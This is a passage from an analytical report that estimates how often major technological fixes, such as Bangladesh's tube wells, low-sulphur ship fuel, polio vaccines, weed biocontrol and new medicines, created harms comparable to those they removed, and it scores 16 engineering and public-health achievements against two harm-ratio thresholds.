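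The water contained far fewer bacteria but often contained arsenic, which minerals in Ganges delta sediment release when oxygen is low. Arsenic has no taste or smell, and it takes years to cause cancer and heart disease. About 41 per cent of the population drank water with more than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the WHO guideline, according to *The Effect of Arsenic Mitigation Interventions on Disease Burden in Bangladesh*. About 25 per cent, or some 27 million people at the time of the 1991 census, drank water above Bangladesh's own limit of 50 micrograms.

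Much of the evidence on deaths comes from HEALS, a long-running study in Araihazar, near Dhaka. Its researchers tested 5,966 wells and recruited 11,746 adults who had mainly drunk from one of them for at least three years (*Association between Arsenic Exposure from Drinking Water and Longitudinal Change*). Adults who drank more arsenic had higher death rates. *Increased Childhood Mortality and Arsenic in Drinking Water in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Rahman, Sohel and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar pattern among 58,406 children and teenagers. Only 185 of them died from causes other than accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng estimated in 2012 that arsenic in drinking water was killing about 43,000 Bangladeshis a year.

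Nobody measured how many children the wells saved. The share of children who died before the age of five fell from about 22 per cent in 1970 to 9 per cent in 2000, and Bangladesh had roughly 3.5 million births a year. If the wells account for a tenth of the fall, they were preventing about 45,000 deaths a year by 2000, and the harm ratio is close to 1. If they account for a third, the ratio is about 0.3. The wells would miss the lenient threshold only if they accounted for almost all of the fall, which is not believable, because vaccines and better treatment also saved many children. It is less clear whether they meet the strict threshold. Arsenic mostly kills adults, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would at least halve the ratio.

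Doctors in the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal diagnosed arsenic poisoning from wells in 1983. Bangladesh's public health engineers found arsenic in its wells in 1993, but a national testing campaign began only around 2000. Workers tested about 5 million wells and painted the spouts red for unsafe water and green for safe water. Many families with a red well switched to a neighbour's green one, and others got new, deeper wells that reached cleaner water.

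Switching seems to help even after years of exposure. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 11,000 HEALS participants over about 20 years. People whose urinary arsenic levels had fallen from high to low were about half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels had stayed high. The researchers did not assign people to wells at random, so those who switched may have been more careful about their health in other ways. But other evidence also suggests that the damage is partly reversible. In *Arsenic Reduction in Drinking Water and Improvement in Skin Lesions*, Seow, Pan and colleagues (2012) followed 550 people with skin damage from arsenic and found that the damage was more likely to heal in those whose exposure fell.

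### Oral rehydration therapy

Diarrhoea usually kills by dehydration, and a patient with severe cholera can lose a litre of fluid an hour. Until the late 1960s, the standard treatment was a drip into a vein, which required sterile fluid and trained staff. Drinking plain water doesn't help much, because a sick intestine absorbs it poorly. But a protein in the intestine carries sodium and glucose into the body together, and water follows them. This protein still works during cholera, so a drink with the right amounts of salt and sugar can replace the fluid a patient loses.

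Researchers showed in 1968 that a drink of water, sugar and salts worked for cholera patients in Dhaka. In 1971, as millions fled the war in what became Bangladesh, cholera broke out in a refugee camp and the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran out of drips. His team gave patients the drink instead, mixing it in drums, and the death rate among patients fell from about 30 per cent to under 4 per cent. During the 1980s, the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent workers to teach more than 12 million households to make the drink from a pinch of salt, a handful of unrefined sugar and half a litre of water.

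Diarrhoea killed nearly 5 million young children a year around 1980 and kills about half a million now. Cleaner water, better nutrition and vaccines all contributed to the fall, but by common estimates oral rehydration therapy has saved over 50 million lives. Its main danger is a mixture with too much salt, which can cause fits and, rarely, death. The treatment would need to have killed 5 million people to meet the lenient threshold, and nothing suggests a toll near that. Doctors raised concerns about the salt content in the 1980s, and in 2002 WHO and UNICEF adopted a weaker solution that also reduced vomiting.

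Some of the children who avoided diarrhoea because of a tube well would have survived it anyway once their mothers knew how to mix the oral rehydration drink. If we compare what happened with a Bangladesh that had oral rehydration therapy but no wells, rather than one that had neither, the wells saved fewer lives and their harm ratio is higher.

### Low-sulphur ship fuel

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the maximum sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Ships' sulphur emissions fell by about 80 per cent. Burning sulphur produces fine particles that damage the heart and lungs, and the rule was meant to prevent an estimated 30,000 premature deaths a year, according to Live Science's *Cutting pollution from the shipping industry accidentally increased global warming, study suggests*. Sofiev and colleagues calculated in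 2018 that it would prevent about 137,000.

The particles had also been cooling the planet. They reflect sunlight, and they brighten clouds because droplets form around them, which divides the same amount of water into more, smaller droplets. With fewer particles, more sunlight reaches the sea. *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* (Jordan and Henry) estimates that the planet absorbs an extra 0.139 watts per square metre. Most recent models put this number near 0.1, still about twice the heat that all HFCs trapped in 2020. They suggest 0.04 to 0.14°C of extra warming by 2030.

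The size of the effect is disputed. In 2024 researchers argued that the rule could at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s, Live Science reported. Scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre replied that the calculation counted part of the effect twice. They also said its estimate of 0.2 watts per square metre was consistent with other models because it was an average over the oceans alone. Averaged over the whole planet, the figure is about 0.14.

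Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, think those other models give similar results only because they share a mistake. In most of them, the sulphate particles that ships emit directly are fairly large, but measurements of exhaust plumes show mainly particles less than 90 nanometres across. At the smaller sizes Smith and colleagues tested, the same mass of sulphur makes 10 to 79 times as many particles, and so affects clouds more. When they reduced the particle size in one climate model, the extra heat rose from 0.10 watts to between 0.19 and 0.31. Assuming that more of the sulphur leaves the ship as particles raised it to 0.41.

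Smith and colleagues also compared the model with satellite estimates for three ocean regions. The usual settings produced much smaller changes in cloud than the satellites showed, while the new settings with the strongest effect produced roughly half the observed change. That supports a higher number, but models of this kind are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, and they acknowledge that this limits their result too.

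Converting warming into deaths requires a large assumption, such as that WHO's projection of about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050 corresponds to 1.5°C of warming. Each tenth of a degree would then cause about 17,000 deaths a year, and the usual range of 0.04 to 0.14°C would cause 7,000 to 24,000. That gives a harm ratio between 0.05 and 0.8, depending mostly on how many deaths the cleaner air prevents. If the warming is three times as large, as Smith and colleagues' highest estimate implies, the ratio could reach 2.4. The rule probably meets the lenient threshold, but it meets the strict one only if the warming is near the top of the range and the health benefit near the bottom.

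Scientists had predicted this effect. Smith and colleagues cite 1999 work on the cooling effect of sulphur from ships, and a 2009 study that estimated the effect of this limit at about 0.3 watts. The IMO adopted the limit in 2008 and confirmed its starting date in 2016. Keeping the old fuel would have hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases, but the deaths from air pollution would have continued indefinitely.

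### Smallpox vaccination and eradication

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a much milder virus, protected against smallpox. Vaccination removed the disease from Europe and North America, but it was still killing about 2 million people a year when WHO intensified its eradication campaign in 1967.

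The campaign succeeded partly because smallpox has no animal host and causes an obvious rash. Health workers could find each patient and vaccinate everyone nearby, which stopped outbreaks even where many other people had no protection. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England.

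The smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. Even 5 billion vaccinations at that rate would cause 5,000 deaths, fewer than smallpox caused in a single day in 1967. People also lost some protection against mpox, a related virus, when vaccination stopped, but mpox has killed only a tiny fraction as many people as smallpox did.

The larger danger is that smallpox could return to a world where most people have never had the vaccine. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus, and WHO's members have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy it. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of it in a storage room. Destroying every sample would not remove the danger. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had spent about $100,000 making horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from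 DNA they ordered by mail.

Eradication would meet the lenient threshold only if a return of smallpox had an expected toll of at least 200,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the toll in 1967. A release that killed 20 million people would need a 1 per cent chance of happening each year to reach that figure. The real risk seems lower, since several governments hold large stocks of vaccine and health workers know how to contain the disease, but the probability of a deliberate release is very uncertain.

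### Oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened polioviruses. They multiply in the gut and produce immunity there. They can also spread to other people and immunise them too. The vaccine is cheap and needs no needles, so volunteers can give it to millions of children in a few days.

The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine paralyses someone about once in every 2.7 million doses, according to WHO. A harder problem arises where few children have been vaccinated, because the virus can spread between unprotected children for months and regain its ability to paralyse. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, by Namageyo-Funa, Greene and colleagues, reports 74 such outbreaks, with 672 cases of polio, between January 2023 and June 2024. WHO (2026) lists 463 cases from outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus in 2024, 245 in 2025 and 95 in 2026 up to 28 July. Wild virus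 caused 99, 52 and 18 cases in the same periods.

The vaccine virus therefore causes about five times as many recorded cases as the wild virus, but wild polio is rare because of the vaccines. Badizadegan, Kalkowska and Thompson (2022), in *Polio by the Numbers*, estimated that polio vaccines of all kinds prevented 5 million cases of paralysis from 1960 to 1987 and another 24 million from 1988 to 2021. The later period averages about 700,000 prevented cases a year, nearly 3,000 times the number of vaccine-derived cases in 2025.

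The oral vaccine directly caused 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year before 2016, according to *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024). Even at 400 a year since 1960, plus several thousand outbreak cases, the total is about 30,000. The harm ratio is around 0.001, or 0.002 if the vaccine prevented only 16 million cases, the figure in *OPV Cessation*, a page by GPEI, the partnership that runs the eradication campaign.

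The attempt to remove this small harm went badly. Wild type 2 virus, one of the three types of polio, last appeared in 1999. After that, the type 2 part of the vaccine protected only against disease that the vaccine itself could cause. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within two weeks to a vaccine without it. Fewer children were then immune to type 2, and vaccine-derived virus that was already circulating spread among those who weren't. Molodecky and Sutter call the switch a failure. Over the next eight years, type 2 outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children, compared with about 300 over a similar period before the switch.

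The type 2 part of the vaccine had been directly causing roughly 80 to 200 cases of paralysis a year, so removing it prevented roughly 600 to 1,600 cases in eight years. The outbreaks caused about 3,000 more cases than before, which gives the switch itself a harm ratio of between 2 and 5. Some of these cases were avoidable. Molodecky and Sutter put most of the blame on slow and inadequate responses to outbreaks. GPEI acknowledges shortcomings but says cases fell by about 60 per cent between 2020 and 2023.

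### What the second fixes cost

Unleaded petrol ended most new lead pollution from cars for a few cents a litre. It could not undo the harm to people who had grown up breathing lead, and lead from exhausts remains in the soil beside many old roads. MTBE, one of the additives American refiners used instead of lead, leaked from storage tanks and contaminated drinking water.

The campaign to test wells in Bangladesh reduced arsenic exposure, but tens of millions of people there still drink water with arsenic above the WHO guideline. Some of those who gave up a contaminated well went back to ponds, or walked to a distant well and stored the water at home, where bacteria could grow in it. Buchmann, Field and colleagues reported in 2019 that child mortality after the campaign was higher in households with contaminated wells than among neighbours with clean wells, though there had been little difference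 before. If they are right, this second fix led to the deaths of some children, and the original wells had saved more children than critics assumed.

GPEI has spent more than $1.8 billion responding to type 2 outbreaks since the switch. Since 2021 it has had a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. Health workers have given over 1.2 billion doses of it in 42 countries, but outbreaks continue.

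Nothing has yet replaced the cooling lost when ships switched to cleaner fuel. Some researchers want to restore it without the air pollution by spraying salt particles into clouds over the sea to brighten them, but nobody has tried this on a large scale.

Smallpox vaccination had side effects, but they ended without a second fix. The campaign that began in 1967 cost about $300 million and eradicated the disease, so countries could stop vaccinating.

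## What do fields that keep complete records show?

Serious harm is rare in the fields with the most complete records. Scientists have released over 500 organisms to control weeds, and fewer than 1 per cent are known to have significantly harmed other plants. Excluding organisms that did not work and allowing for poor monitoring raises that rate to roughly 2 to 6 per cent. About 4 per cent of new medicines in Canada later left the market, mostly for safety reasons. Looser definitions of harm give much higher figures in both fields.

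### Why a full list is better than famous cases

Suppose a field made 500 attempts and five went badly. If people wrote about all five failures but only ten of the successes, a third of the accounts would describe failures, although the true failure rate is 1 per cent. A complete record avoids this selection bias by listing every attempt before anyone knows how it will turn out. Drug regulators have such a list because companies need their approval to sell a new medicine.

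Biological control, the release of one species to suppress another, has long lists of releases and notorious failures. Revive & Restore's *A Focus On “Intended Consequences” To Drive Conservation Action* attributes the "horror stories" people remember, such as cane toads in Australia and mongooses in Hawaii, to commercial introductions rather than conservation work.

Published studies can also give a distorted picture, because ecologists have more reason to study a release that went wrong. *Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications* (Pearson, Clark and Hahn, 2021) reviewed studies of species that people had deliberately introduced or wiped out, and found that just 51 per cent of cases had only the intended outcome. But a review by Novak, Phelan and Weber, summarised in Revive & Restore's *Intended Consequences*, covered 3,014 biological control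 agents and found that only 42 (1.4 per cent) had damaged whole ecosystems. An unintended outcome can be trivial, so the two figures measure different things, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The lower figure also has problems. Revive & Restore, which promotes new genetic tools for conservation, published the review as part of a "deliberate counterweight" to worries about unintended consequences. Strayer (2022), in *Comment*, argued that the review overestimated the benefits of moving species and played down the risks.

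### Organisms released against weeds

An imported plant often spreads because the insects and diseases that attack it at home are missing. Scientists look for one of these natural enemies, test whether it also attacks other plants, and release it. If it survives and breeds, it spreads without further help. The main danger is that it will also attack crops or native plants.

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, searched the literature and consulted experts to find out how often weed biocontrol agents had harmed non-target species. They counted 512 agents and graded the damage on a five-step scale. The table groups the agents by the worst damage each one did.

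| Level | Effect on other plants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None known | No recorded attack | 469 |
| Minimal | Occasional feeding, with little successful breeding | 33 |
| Minor | Seasonal damage to under half the plants, which recover | 6 |
| Moderate | Lower reproduction across a population | 2 |
| Major | Plants die and the population clearly shrinks | 1 |
| Massive | Rapid decline, with a risk of losing the species | 1 |

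Suckling and Sforza call an effect significant if it is moderate or worse, because effects of that size reduce plant populations. Over 99 per cent of agents had no known significant effect. The four exceptions were three beetles that attacked native thistles and a moth that attacked native cacti.

The cactus moth became famous for suppressing invasive cacti in Australia. People released it on Caribbean islands in 1957, and it later reached Florida, where nobody had chosen to release it. It has brought no benefit there and threatens one of North America's rarest cacti.

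A significant effect on this scale does not necessarily meet the strict or lenient threshold, because the scale measures damage to other plants but ignores the benefit of controlling the weed. In the United States, the major weed programmes of the twentieth century brought net benefits of over $180 million a year, mostly by saving money on herbicides, but it is hard to weigh such sums against the decline of a thistle population.

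Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, used a much looser definition of harm, counting any attack in the field on a native or useful plant. They found that 60 of 457 agents (13.1 per cent) had made such attacks. But many attacks were brief, for instance when insects had eaten most of the weed and moved on to whatever grew nearby. Only 18 agents (3.9 per cent) could live on another plant permanently, and only two (0.4 per cent) seemed able to reduce its population. The last figure excludes the cactus moth because it was not deliberately released in Florida.

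### The rate among agents that worked

An agent that dies out soon after its release neither does lasting harm nor controls any weeds, so including such agents makes biological control look safer than it is. The relevant rate is the one among agents that worked, because the harm ratio compares a new problem with a harm that the fix reduced.

*Biological Control of Weeds* (2020), edited by Winston, Day and colleagues, is a world catalogue of releases that records whether each agent survived. In its data up to 2012, 332 of 468 agents became established in at least one place, and 172 damaged a weed enough to reduce the need for other control methods, at least in some areas. If all four harmful agents are among those 172, the rate of significant harm rises from 0.8 to 2.3 per cent. Suckling and Sforza report a lower success rate in New Zealand, where 24 per cent of agents brought a clear benefit.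 At that rate, about 123 of all 512 agents would have worked, and the rate of significant harm among them would be 3.3 per cent.

The looser measure is also higher for releases in which the agent became abundant. Hinz and colleagues found attacks on other plants after 13.7 per cent of those releases, compared with 8.0 per cent of all releases.

These rates also depend on whether anyone looked for damage. New Zealand has surveyed its agents unusually thoroughly, and 8 of the 33 surveyed (24 per cent) attacked other plants, according to Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts*. That is nearly twice the world average. Researchers elsewhere have probably missed serious harm less often than minor attacks, because a collapsing plant population is easier to notice than a few chewed leaves. If they have missed both equally often, the rate of serious harm among agents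 that worked would be about 4 to 6 per cent. The New Zealand surveys found only minimal or minor damage, but a sample of 33 is too small to rule out a true rate of serious harm as high as 9 per cent.

The correction could be much larger for Novak's list, which includes agents against insects and other pests. Seehausen (2021) cites a global analysis in which only about 10 per cent of insects introduced to control insect pests succeeded. If only a tenth of the 3,014 agents had worked and all 42 harmful ones were among them, the rate of harm would be 14 per cent instead of 1.4. That is an upper limit, because agents against weeds succeed more often and some of the harmful agents may have failed to control their pests.

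### Natural enemies in Latin America

In the most recent count, *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026) used a book of national histories to identify 1,099 natural enemies that people have tested or used against pests in Latin America and the Caribbean. These included predators and parasitoids, which are insects whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it. Only one invertebrate, the harlequin ladybird (*Harmonia axyridis*), had documented harmful effects on other species. It eats many insects besides aphids, and native ladybirds declined in four countries after it arrived. Two vertebrates also did damage: the cane toad, which reached several Caribbean islands around 1830, and the Indian mongoose, which was brought to Jamaica in 1872 to kill rats in the sugar cane and also ate birds, reptiles and amphibians.

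Three harmful species out of 1,099 is 0.3 per cent, but about 700 of the 1,099 were native to the region, so using them carried much less risk. Only around 170 of the imported invertebrates both established themselves and reduced a pest. Adding the toad and the mongoose, which also helped control pests, gives three harmful species out of about 173, or 1.7 per cent.

Van Lenteren and Bueno also checked an international database of insect introductions. It listed 387 species imported into the region, of which 57 had significantly reduced a pest. None of the imported species that became established had recorded side effects. The harlequin ladybird was missing because the database covers only introductions meant to be permanent, and growers had released the ladybird for short-term control. A carefully kept list can therefore omit a failure if its definition of an attempt is too narrow.

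People who work in biological control wrote all these reviews and supplied the reports they rely on. Van Lenteren and Bueno also edited the book they used as a source. They acknowledge that hardly anyone monitored side effects until about 50 years ago, and that small declines in native species could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Medicines and the choice of threshold

Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, followed all 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2 per cent) had left the market. Nineteen left for safety reasons, two after evidence that they did not work well enough, and one because of concerns about how the company had run its trials. Lexchin cites similar rates, for different periods, in the United States (2.9 per cent) and Europe (5.5 per cent).

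A safety withdrawal is the closest equivalent to the strict threshold, because it usually means that the drug's risks outweigh its benefits. But a regulator may withdraw a useful drug because a safer one exists, and a withdrawal gives little information about how many people the drug had already harmed or helped. Each drug also counts only once, even one as widely used as rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart problems and was Canada's tenth most prescribed medicine the year before its withdrawal.

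The Canadian rate may still rise, because Lexchin could follow the newest drugs for only a little over three years. Half the withdrawals came more than three and a half years after approval, and one came after 21 years.

The failure rate is much higher when milder regulatory responses count as failures. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examines 52 cancer drugs that American regulators approved between 2011 and 2020 on early evidence, such as signs that a tumour was responding. The regulators later took safety action on 36 of them (69 per cent), usually adding a warning to the label. Six drugs (11.5 per cent) received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two (3.8 per cent) left the market for safety reasons.

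The pattern is similar for other medicines. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 new American drugs. Within about 12 years, 32 per cent had a withdrawal, boxed warning or official safety announcement, but only three (1.4 per cent) were withdrawn. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports that 69 per cent of the American drugs for rare diseases it covers had safety-related label changes, and none was permanently withdrawn for safety reasons.

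None of these measures matches the lenient threshold. A boxed warning shows that a side effect can be severe, but not whether the drug does a tenth as much harm as good. A cancer drug that occasionally damages the liver may still be far better than no treatment.

### Medical practices that trials overturned

Medicine also has records that let researchers count treatments that turned out not to work. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,017 trials and identifies 396 "medical reversals", established practices that a trial found to be no better than an older or simpler alternative. That is 13 per cent of all the trials, but 24 per cent of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The rest tested new practices, which could not be reversals.

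Other reviews give different results. In cancer care, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 per cent. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one leading journal, where 40 per cent of the articles that re-examined an established practice found evidence against it.

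These rates do not apply to medical practices in general, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. Even if the list of trials is complete, nobody has a list of all the practices doctors use.

Most reversals also involve fixes that failed, rather than fixes that created a new problem. In one trial, about half of some 2,500 stroke patients received long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots were about as common with the stockings as without them, but 5 per cent of the patients who wore them had problems such as skin damage, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The harm ratio would be misleadingly high for such modest damage.

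### Why world-changing fixes may do worse

Fixes on the scale of antibiotics or CFCs are probably more dangerous than weed-eating beetles. Billions of people use them, so a small harm per person adds up, and some of their worst effects arise only from everyone's combined use. Penicillin would count as a success in any list of drug withdrawals, because it is safe for most patients and still on sale. Such a list leaves out antibiotic resistance, which can harm people who never took the drug, because it records only harm to those who did.

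Modern medicines and biological control agents also go through tests designed to catch the failures that experts expect. Before 1960, scientists did little testing of weed-control agents or checked mainly that they would not eat crops, and 12 per cent of the agents from that era went on to attack other plants permanently. The figure for agents first released between 1991 and 2008 was 1 per cent, according to Hinz and colleagues. Newer agents have had less time to spread, which may explain some of the fall, but better tests and stricter rules are the likelier explanation. Leaded petrol and CFCs went on sale without any comparable test of their effects on the wider world, so the early agents are probably a better guide to such fixes than the recent ones.

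The effect of reversibility is less clear. Doctors can stop prescribing a dangerous drug within weeks, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades after a ban. But insects released for biological control are nearly impossible to remove once established, and their rate of serious harm is still low. Careful testing can apparently make even an irreversible fix fairly safe if people know what to test for. With a new kind of fix they often don't, and they don't have hundreds of earlier attempts to learn from. A rate of a few per cent is therefore more likely to be a lower limit than a good estimate of how often large, untested fixes go wrong.

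## How often, then, does it happen?

Roughly one in eight major technological fixes has probably created a problem at least as large as the harm it removed, and about one in three has created a problem at least a tenth as large. Both figures are rough, because they come from only 16 cases and people can reasonably disagree about more than half of those fixes.

### No published rate

Nobody seems to have published an overall rate, and writers on the subject tend to use words instead of numbers. The economic historian Mokyr (2013), in *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, says that technological progress creates new problems "more often than not", though he expects people to solve those too. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls trade-offs between risks "pervasive".

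Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (*The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, 2008) reviewed numerous cases in which a measure against one risk had supposedly created another, and concluded that only a small number were real trade-offs. One of their reasons was that a safer alternative had often been available. A fix still did damage even if the damage was avoidable, so their conclusion is compatible with a high harm ratio.

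The closest thing to a scored list is *The Diminishing Returns on Innovation*, a blog essay that ranks major inventions partly by asking which one its author would rather lose. It finds that the benefits of almost all of them outweigh the costs, with social media a possible exception. The author calls the scores subjective.

Researchers' lack of interest may be one reason for the gap. Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012), in *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, found only 26 articles on the unintended and undesirable consequences of innovation, about one in every 1,000 articles on innovation. They searched for articles with "innovation" in the title, so they would have missed most research on antibiotic resistance or ozone. But that research rarely compares one fix with another, so the estimate that follows is this report's own.

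### Correcting for selection bias

A count from memory overstates how often fixes backfire, but we can correct it if we know how much more likely people are to remember a backfire than a success. If half of the remembered cases backfired, the remembered odds of a backfire are 1 to 1. If people are five times as likely to remember a backfire, the true odds are 1 to 5, or one case in six (about 17 per cent).

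Of the 12 fixes covered so far, six probably meet the lenient threshold: the Green Revolution, CFCs, nuclear deterrence, leaded petrol, tube wells and low-sulphur ship fuel. Half is far too high for an overall rate, because several of these fixes are famous for the damage they did. Nobody has measured how much more likely fixes that meet the threshold were than others to make the list. If they were five times as likely, the true rate would be 17 per cent, but it would be 33 per cent if they were only twice as likely and 9 per cent if they were ten times as likely.

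Collected cases can also be misclassified. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless activity. They agreed with the critics on only four, including the American swine flu programme of 1976. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and set a demanding standard for calling something harmless, but even a much looser standard would leave many of the critics' examples in doubt.

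### Two lists made for other purposes

A better sample is the US National Academy of Engineering's (NAE's) list of the 20 greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century, published in 2000 and compiled without backfires in mind. The NAE judged achievements mainly by how much they had improved people's quality of life. According to Physics Today's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century* (2000), engineering societies made 105 nominations, including the Panama Canal and frozen food. A committee of 29 cut these to 48, merged many of them into broader categories and agreed on 20.

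The NAE wanted to show the public that engineering was important and exciting, so the list favours successes. Wulf (2000), then the academy's president, wrote in *Great Achievements and Grand Challenges* that removing any of the 20 would leave the world "a much less hospitable" place. If that is right, none of them did more harm than good.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar list for health, *Ten Great Public Health Achievements* (1999), choosing entries for their effect on death, illness and disability in the United States. The list describes their benefits in some detail and has almost nothing on side effects.

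This count leaves out ten of the NAE's entries because they did not reduce an identifiable large harm: aeroplanes, electronics, radio and television, computers, telephones, spacecraft, the internet, lasers and fibre optics, high-performance materials, and household appliances. Some of them have done damage, but there is no large death toll or disease to compare it with. The count also leaves out highways, because their benefits and harms are mostly those of cars, so nine entries remain.

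Seven of the CDC's ten achievements remain once three are removed. Recognizing that tobacco is dangerous was a discovery rather than a technology, and rules did much to make workplaces safer. The control of infectious diseases came mainly from clean water and antibiotics, which are already on the NAE's list.

The table gives a verdict on all 16 at both thresholds. "Disputed" means that a reasonable choice about what to count could change the verdict.

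| Fix, and the harm it reduced | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification (smoke and fires from lamps and stoves) | Not met: electric shocks kill far fewer people than indoor smoke | Disputed: coal-fired power stations pollute the air |
| Cars (horse accidents, manure, isolation) | Disputed: depends on whether easier travel counts as harm removed | Met: about 1.2 million road deaths a year |
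| Water supply and sewers (typhoid, cholera) | Not met: they almost eliminated both diseases in rich countries | Not met: lead pipes did harm, but probably much less |
| Farm machinery (hunger, heavy labour) | Not met: food became cheaper and more plentiful | Disputed: soil erosion and lost farm work are hard to value |
| Air conditioning and refrigeration (heat, spoiled food) | Not met: they protect food, medicines and people | Disputed: CFCs thinned the ozone layer and warmed the climate |
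| Medical imaging (undetected disease) | Not met: doctors need scans to treat many deadly conditions | Not met: radiation causes some cancers, but probably too few |
| Health technologies (infection, organ failure) | Not met: antibiotics save more people than resistance kills | Disputed: antibiotics are a borderline case |
| Petroleum and other fossil fuels (cold, hunger, heavy labour) | Disputed: depends on which alternative was available | Met: climate damage and air pollution |
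| Nuclear technologies (coal smoke, great-power war) | Disputed: possible only if weapons count | Disputed: probable only if weapons count |
| Vaccination (smallpox, polio, measles) | Not met: deaths from vaccines are very rare | Not met: even the oral polio vaccine is far below 0.1 |
| Vehicle safety (road deaths) | Not met: seat belts and airbags save many more people than they kill | Not met: early airbags killed some children, but carmakers improved them |
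| Treatment of heart disease and stroke | Not met: death rates fell by about half | Not met: fatal side effects are much rarer than deaths prevented |
| Food fortification (rickets, goitre, pellagra) | Not met: all three almost disappeared in the United States | Not met: overdoses are rare |
| Care of mothers and babies (deaths around birth) | Not met: American infant mortality fell by 90 per cent | Not met: excess oxygen blinded some premature babies, but few compared with those saved |
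| Family planning (deaths of mothers and infants) | Not met: serious side effects are rare | Disputed: it contributes to ageing populations |
| Fluoridated water (tooth decay) | Not met: decay in children fell by 40 to 70 per cent | Disputed: researchers disagree about effects on children's brains |

Several verdicts depend on how broadly an entry is defined. CFCs probably meet the strict threshold compared with the toxic refrigerants they replaced, but the NAE honoured refrigeration itself. If each tenth of a degree of warming causes 17,000 deaths a year, as assumed for ship fuel, then warming and skin cancer from CFCs cause roughly 22,000 to 44,000 deaths a year. Refrigeration and air conditioning would miss the lenient threshold if they prevent more than ten times as many, or 220,000 to 440,000 a year. They might prevent that many, since they protect vaccines and food as well as people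 in heatwaves.

Family planning is disputed for a different reason. Mokyr calls the "relentless aging of societies" the unintended consequence of contraception, since smaller generations of workers must support more retired people. But people are also living longer, and many couples would have had fewer children anyway, so it is unclear how much of this burden is due to contraception.

### Cars

People bought cars mainly to travel, but cars also removed some of the harm that horses did. Horses kicked and trampled people, and their manure attracted flies that spread disease. By a widely repeated count, horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed about 200 people in 1900 in New York, a city of 3.4 million. That is about 6 deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, they would kill roughly 480,000 people a year worldwide today.

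Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to WHO. Dividing that by 480,000 gives a harm ratio of 2.5, well above the strict threshold. The ratio is crude, since New York had unusually busy streets and many of the 1.2 million die on motorcycles or under lorries. But to miss the lenient threshold, cars would have to prevent 12 million deaths a year, about a fifth of all deaths in the world. Ambulances and quicker trips to hospital save many people, but surely not that many.

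Cars look better if being unable to travel also counts as a harm. WHO says crashes cost most countries about 3 per cent of their economic output, which would be about $3.5 trillion a year worldwide. The benefit of cars over trains, buses and bicycles is probably larger than that, because people willingly spend so much on driving. But it would need to exceed $35 trillion, or 30 per cent of world output, to bring the ratio below 0.1. Cars therefore meet the lenient threshold either way, but meet the strict one only if deaths alone are compared.

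Safer vehicles and roads, seat belts and less drunk driving, the fix for this problem on the CDC's list, have greatly reduced American road deaths. Airbags were part of that effort, but they caused a smaller problem. Wiener describes how early airbags saved adults but killed children, until parents moved children to the back seat and carmakers designed airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

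### Petroleum and other fossil fuels

The NAE's entry covers only petroleum, but coal and natural gas do the same kinds of damage, so it makes sense to judge all three together. Mokyr gives the history of coal as an example of one problem leading to another. Steam engines replaced water mills, windmills and horses, and coal smoke gave London its smog. Burning coal and other fossil fuels later turned out to warm the planet.

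The benefits of fossil fuels are enormous. They heat homes, power tractors and supply the energy for making nitrogen fertiliser, without which farmers could feed far fewer people. They also made industrial economies possible before anyone could build a solar panel.

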